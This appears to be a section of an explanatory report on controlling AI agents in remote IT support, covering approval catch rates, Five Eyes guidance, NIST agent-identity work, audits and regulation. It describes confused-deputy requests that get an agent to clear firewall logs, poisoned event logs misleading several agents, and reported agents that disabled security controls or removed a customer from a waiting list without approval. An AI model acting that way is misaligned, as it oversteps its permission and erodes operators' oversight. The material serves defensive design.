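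People who approve 93% of requests aren't necessarily careless. If only one request in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests. A careless reviewer could also reach 93% by refusing 7% of requests at random. To judge the safeguard, a company needs to know what share of harmful requests people refuse, which ordinary usage figures don't include.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a controlled study that would mix planted harmful requests with ordinary ones and compare single prompts with grouped and explained requests. They would measure how often people approve the harmful requests and how long they take. They also want the explanation to come from facts held by the permission service, such as the task and the exact permission, not from the agent's own account.

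Wrong denials can make approval less reliable. If a helpdesk handled 50 tasks a day and Noyan's 23% applied, 11 or 12 tasks would stop because they lacked a permission they needed. A technician would have to grant the permission each time, and would be right to do so. After a few weeks, the technician would have little reason to expect the next request to be different.

None of this evidence comes from a remote-support session. Noyan's tasks came from an invented company, Yang and colleagues simulated their tools, and Claude Code's users were mostly doing programming work, so the percentages don't transfer to a helpdesk. A repair agent will probably still tend to use a stronger tool after an error, because it also calls tools and reads error messages. Software that predicts permissions from a ticket will also sometimes grant too few. Approval mistakes may do more harm on a laptop, which keeps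 no earlier versions to restore.

### Hypothetical example: 50 approvals a day

Suppose a technician receives 50 approval requests a day from an agent like Tia that asks before each change. Suppose also that one request in 500 is harmful, and that the technician catches 70% of the harmful ones. These numbers are assumptions.

The technician then sees 50 ÷ 500 = 0.1 harmful requests a day and approves 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 a day, or about one every 33 working days. Over a year of 220 working days, the technician answers 11,000 requests, of which 22 are harmful, and approves about seven of the harmful ones. Twenty technicians would together approve three harmful requests a week.

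| Share of harmful requests caught | Let through per working day | One passes about every |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (refusals at random) | 0.093 | 11 working days |
| 70% | 0.03 | 33 working days |
| 90% | 0.01 | 100 working days |
| 99% | 0.001 | 1,000 working days |

Reducing the number of approval requests helps if the technician then reads each one more carefully. If the company approves routine restarts by policy and the technician sees only ten requests a day, those ten may still include the same harmful ones. If closer reading raised the share of harmful requests the technician catches from 70% to 90%, two thirds fewer would get through. The company also has to make sure its policy doesn't automatically approve harmful restarts.

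A company can estimate its own catch rate by planting test requests, such as a request to delete the VPN profile on the wrong laptop, and having the broker block them even if the technician approves. It would need many test requests for a precise estimate. If technicians caught 14 out of 20, the measured rate would be 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Under the other assumptions above, the low end would mean one harmful action every 19 working days, and the high end one every 67.

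## Government guidance: the Five Eyes document and NIST's identity project

Technicians can carefully review only some of an agent's actions, so a company has to choose which ones. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cyber security agency, published advice on that choice with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Their joint document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers AI agents in general and has no section on remote support.

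The strictest advice, in the introduction, is that organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out any agent that runs commands as SYSTEM. A tool that can only restart one VPN service on an office laptop might still be allowed.

The agencies also suggest considering lower-risk ways to handle repetitive work. If half of a helpdesk's VPN calls end with the same restart, a fixed script could do the restart without a language model, and text planted in a log could not change what the script does.

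### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five kinds and give a scenario or example for each. The last column applies them to a support session.

| Kind of risk | The agencies' example | In a support session |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's broad access to approve payments | A compromised tool gains the endpoint client's SYSTEM rights |
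| Design and configuration | An agent relies on a permission check from start-up | Permission for one repair still works during the next |
| Behaviour | An agent told to maximize uptime turns off security updates to avoid reboots | An agent told to restore the VPN turns off the firewall |
| Structural | One agent accepts another's invented output as true | A repair agent acts on a wrong diagnosis |
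| Accountability | Several agents process a payment and nobody can tell which one caused the error | The log names only the technician |

The agencies' closest example to remote support is an agent that installs updates on company devices and can write almost anywhere in their file systems. An insider without administrator rights asks it to patch all endpoints and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The attack works without hidden text because the agent accepts the request and has the rights to carry it out. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. Anyone who can write a helpdesk ticket could try it, so a broker should check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's.

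A small case in August illustrated the behaviour risk. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), ABC News reported that an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and couldn't undo the removal. An agent could make the same kind of mistake without being attacked if it deleted a VPN profile to complete a repair.

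The scenarios from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are illustrations, and the document doesn't measure how often such failures happen or how well the recommended controls prevent them. The agencies concede that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Their advice is therefore expert judgement, most of it based on older security practice.

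### Identity, credentials and approval

Each agent should have its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The company should keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents running, and refuse access to any that aren't listed. The register doesn't help if an agent signs in as the technician.

The agencies want companies to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends. High-impact or privileged actions should require just-in-time credentials, and the agent should prove its identity again before every privileged call. This is stricter than what several products do. Boundary, for example, checks permission when a connection opens, and tokens for BeyondTrust's gateway normally last at least 30 days.

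The agencies ask companies to classify actions by their likely impact and how easily they can be reversed. A person should approve high-impact actions before they run. Their examples are system resets, network egress (sending data out of the network) and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

This last rule is a useful test for Tia. TeamViewer doesn't explain who or what determines whether a newly generated script changes the device and so needs approval. If the model does, it also determines which of TeamViewer's rules apply to its own script.

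For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend that several agents agree before a person approves them. The agents' agreement may add little, because three agents that use the same model and read the same poisoned event log may all conclude that the profile needs deleting. The technician may then trust the proposal more because three agents support it.

### Holding requests to delete logs

The agencies recommend recording which tools an agent used, what results it got and how its privileges changed. They also recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and using several independent monitoring systems to check the agents' reports against system logs. The agencies acknowledge that complete logs of an agent's work can become very large and repetitive, which makes the important entries hard to find.

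A person should review and approve any request to delete logs or audit records before it runs. In the insider's case, the update agent would install the patch, but the request to clean up the firewall logs would go into a queue, where a reviewer could check who made it and which entries it would delete. The reviewer shouldn't be the technician whose session those entries cover, though the agencies don't specify this.

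A queue works only if the agent can't delete the logs directly. On Windows, an agent running as SYSTEM can clear the event log. Windows records the clearing but attributes it to SYSTEM. The company therefore needs to copy the entries to another machine as Windows writes them.

Ordinary repairs can delete logs too. Reinstalling a VPN client may remove its log files, including the entries that would explain why the client failed. A reinstallation tool should save those files first. If it doesn't, the company should treat the reinstallation as a request to delete logs.

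### Advice that a contract can make binding

None of this guidance binds private companies. The agencies "strongly recommend" their measures, and the document ends with a notice that it is general material and not legal advice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was even less prescriptive in a follow-up on 24 July, which said that oversight "may include" live monitoring, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to halt the agent.

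A customer can make the advice binding by putting it in a contract. A hospital that hires an outside helpdesk could require that every AI agent have its own identity and that a hospital employee approve every request to delete logs. The contract would need more exact wording than the agencies use. "Minimum privileges" is hard to check, but an auditor can easily test whether the agent loses its administrator rights within five minutes of a ticket closing.

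### The VPN repair under the guidance

The agencies don't list helpdesk actions, so applying their advice to the VPN repair takes some interpretation.

| Action | Approval before it runs? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the network settings | No | Changes nothing and has little impact |
| Read the event log | Not for reading it on the laptop, but sending it to an outside model needs a decision | The contents may be sensitive, and egress is one of the agencies' examples |
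| Restart the VPN service | Probably not on an office laptop | Easy to reverse |
| Delete the stored profile | Yes | Hard to reverse |
| Reinstall the client | Yes | Hard to reverse, and may delete logs |

The restart would need approval on a server that carries everyone's VPN traffic, where its impact is much greater. Approving every event log transfer would soon become a routine click, so it makes more sense for the company to decide once which log entries may go to which model provider.

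The guidance doesn't list log fields either, but its recommendations together require the record of the profile deletion to name at least the agent, the technician and the approver. The agent must be named separately because it has its own identity. The technician must be named because the agencies want delegated authority to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of who granted it. The approver must be named because the company should assign responsibility for errors clearly. The agencies don't discuss the device user's consent, so a company could follow all their advice and still leave the employee out of the decision.

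### Why NIST asked about proof

NIST, the US standards institute, has been working on the identity part of the problem through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project in the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, with comments open until 2 April. Most of the paper's substance is in its questions, which include how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, how an agent should act on someone's behalf, and how to connect its identity to the person who approves its actions.

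The questions on auditing are the most relevant to privileged sessions. Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way that others can verify. They also ask how to ensure non-repudiation, which is proof that stops an actor from later denying an action.

The audit record for the deleted VPN profile doesn't quite provide this. It lists Daniel Roth as the approver, but the access broker is the only source for that entry. If Roth denies approving the deletion, the record can't rule out that a faulty or compromised broker created a false entry. A hash chain would show whether anyone altered the entry later, but not whether Roth approved the deletion.

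A digital signature would provide better proof. The broker sends the exact command, the device name and the time to Roth's phone. If he approves, the phone signs that text with a private key that never leaves the phone, so the broker can't create the signature itself. The broker checks the signature with Roth's public key, runs the command and stores the signature with the record. Anyone with the public key can repeat the check later, and it fails if even one character of the signed text has changed.

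The signature proves that someone used Roth's key for this command, but not that he understood the command or that nobody else had his unlocked phone. An agent can sign its actions too, but its signature only identifies the agent. The connection to a person matters most because a company can't hold a language model responsible.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the concept paper's authors, draws on the public comments and warns about agents that run under a person's local account. The post appeared on 27 August, according to Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI*. An agent that runs commands with the person's authorization undermines non-repudiation. A technician could delete a profile by mistake and blame the agent, but if the agent really did delete it, the technician couldn't prove that. If the agent can also use the technician's signing key, even a valid signature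 doesn't show which of them acted.

The post also warns against asking people for approval too often, which it compares to attacks that flood someone's phone with login requests until they accept one. The Five Eyes advice is consistent with this warning because it reserves approval for the actions that matter most. A company that asked for approval of all five steps in the VPN repair would be ignoring the warning.

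One possible remedy in the post is an approved "flight plan" that covers a series of actions. For the VPN, a technician could click once to approve reading the settings, restarting the service and testing the connection. The plan would have to be binding. LogMeIn's virtual technician also works from an approved plan but may depart from it.

### Where the NIST project stands

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a talk scheduled for 10 November. That is a lot for a short paper, though the number doesn't show whether the respondents agreed.

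The demonstration doesn't exist yet. In mid-November the page for the project, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments" and described it as "potential". The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper had "AI". The centre has published a summary of the comments, opened an online resource hub and now accepts feedback continuously. If the project goes ahead, it should eventually produce a practice guide detailing a system built in the centre's laboratories.

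Such a guide would give buyers something to compare with vendors' claims, but it may not cover remote support directly. The concept paper's three possible uses are office work, security analysis and software development. The first phase also excludes external agents from untrusted sources. A company whose own helpdesk runs the agent could probably adapt the results more easily than one that gives an outside contractor's agent access to its laptops.

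### An audit fault without any misuse

Regulated companies have to act before the practice guide comes out, because their auditors already examine what agents may do. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of agents that checked the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. The agents could call tools for credit records, document checks, company policy and bank payments.

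The company's access system was designed for employees with job descriptions. It couldn't limit a credential to one agent's task, so the agents received general service accounts with much broader permissions. An access review then found permissions that no role justified. The fault was that an agent could call tools its cases didn't need, although nobody had misused one.

A helpdesk might have the same fault without noticing. Suppose its repair agent can delete VPN profiles on all 3,000 company laptops, although each ticket concerns only one. A perfect log showing that the agent touched only the right laptop each time wouldn't satisfy this auditor, who wants evidence that it couldn't have touched the others. The company could provide some by giving the agent a ticket for one test laptop, having it request a deletion on another, and showing that the broker refused.

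Auditors also found that the tool-call logs didn't show which applicant's case each call belonged to. The company had to change and retest each tool so that every call included a case number. A remote-support vendor can avoid this rework by designing its tools from the start to include the ticket number in every call.

Guda and colleagues also number the log entries within each case, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. They prove that a program can then decide from the case number alone whether the agent followed their five rules, which include using only permitted tools and the current company policy. The proof assumes that nobody can alter the log and that every tool call goes through the control point. They say that bypassing the control point is the main way the guarantee fails in practice.

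Another problem arose when the compliance team dropped an identity check for some applicants. The new policy was still awaiting sign-off, so the agent kept applying the old one until internal audit noticed. The same delay could be worse at a helpdesk that lets its agent restart a service without approval. If the company withdraws that permission after an outage, the agent might keep restarting the service until someone signs off the change.

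All of this comes from the researchers' own account of a company they don't name, and the audit records are confidential. The finding about unnecessary access is easy to believe, since access reviews have long treated human employees' excess rights the same way. But the account doesn't show how often auditors apply that standard to AI agents, especially outside finance.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers an IT support agent

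Guda and colleagues also connect their audit findings to the EU's AI Act, which creates legal duties for high-risk systems. Providers must build these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Organizations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months and assign oversight to competent people with the authority to stop the system. Software that assesses creditworthiness belongs to a high-risk group whose duties apply from 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026.

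An agent that repairs office VPNs probably isn't high-risk under the Act. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses by purpose, including biometrics, education, recruitment, credit, policing and border control. IT support isn't among them, and administrator rights alone don't put a system on the list.

The answer could change with the agent's job. Annex III covers safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. A support agent that could adjust a safety system at a power station might qualify. An agent might also qualify if an employer used its session records to evaluate technicians, because Annex III also covers monitoring and evaluating workers. A company considering either use should get legal advice before it turns the agent on.

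### A payment-card rule that names individuals

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) already requires some companies to trace administrators' actions to a person. It applies to organizations that store, process or transmit card data, and to systems that could affect the security of that data. Banks and card companies impose it through contracts, though it isn't a law. It normally covers a shop till that handles card numbers but may not cover an ordinary office laptop.

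Version 4.0.1 of PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, requires a unique ID for each user with access to the systems it covers. It allows shared accounts only as exceptions, and every action under one must still be attributable to an individual. Logs must capture everything that people with administrative access do, including the user, time, type of event, origin, result and affected system or data. Companies must keep these logs for 12 months and have the latest three months immediately available. Remote Help's session history goes back at most 30 days, which would fall well short. The logs for a till would also be inadequate if Tia left no traces there because Session Insights was off.

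The standard has rules for people and for accounts that belong to applications or systems, but no separate category for AI agents. If an agent works under the technician's login, the log entries wrongly show the technician as the one who chose the agent's commands. A hurried assessor might accept this because every entry still leads to an individual, but letting an agent use the login arguably breaks the rule on unique IDs.

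An agent with its own account fits the rules for application accounts better. These accounts must have only the access they need, and a person who logs in through one must remain identifiable. But when a technician types "fix the till's VPN" into a chat panel and the agent runs the commands, nobody logs in interactively, and the standard doesn't specify whether the commands are the technician's actions or the application's. Until the standard's publisher clarifies this, a retailer can satisfy both readings by giving the agent its own account and recording the technician's name beside every command the agent runs.
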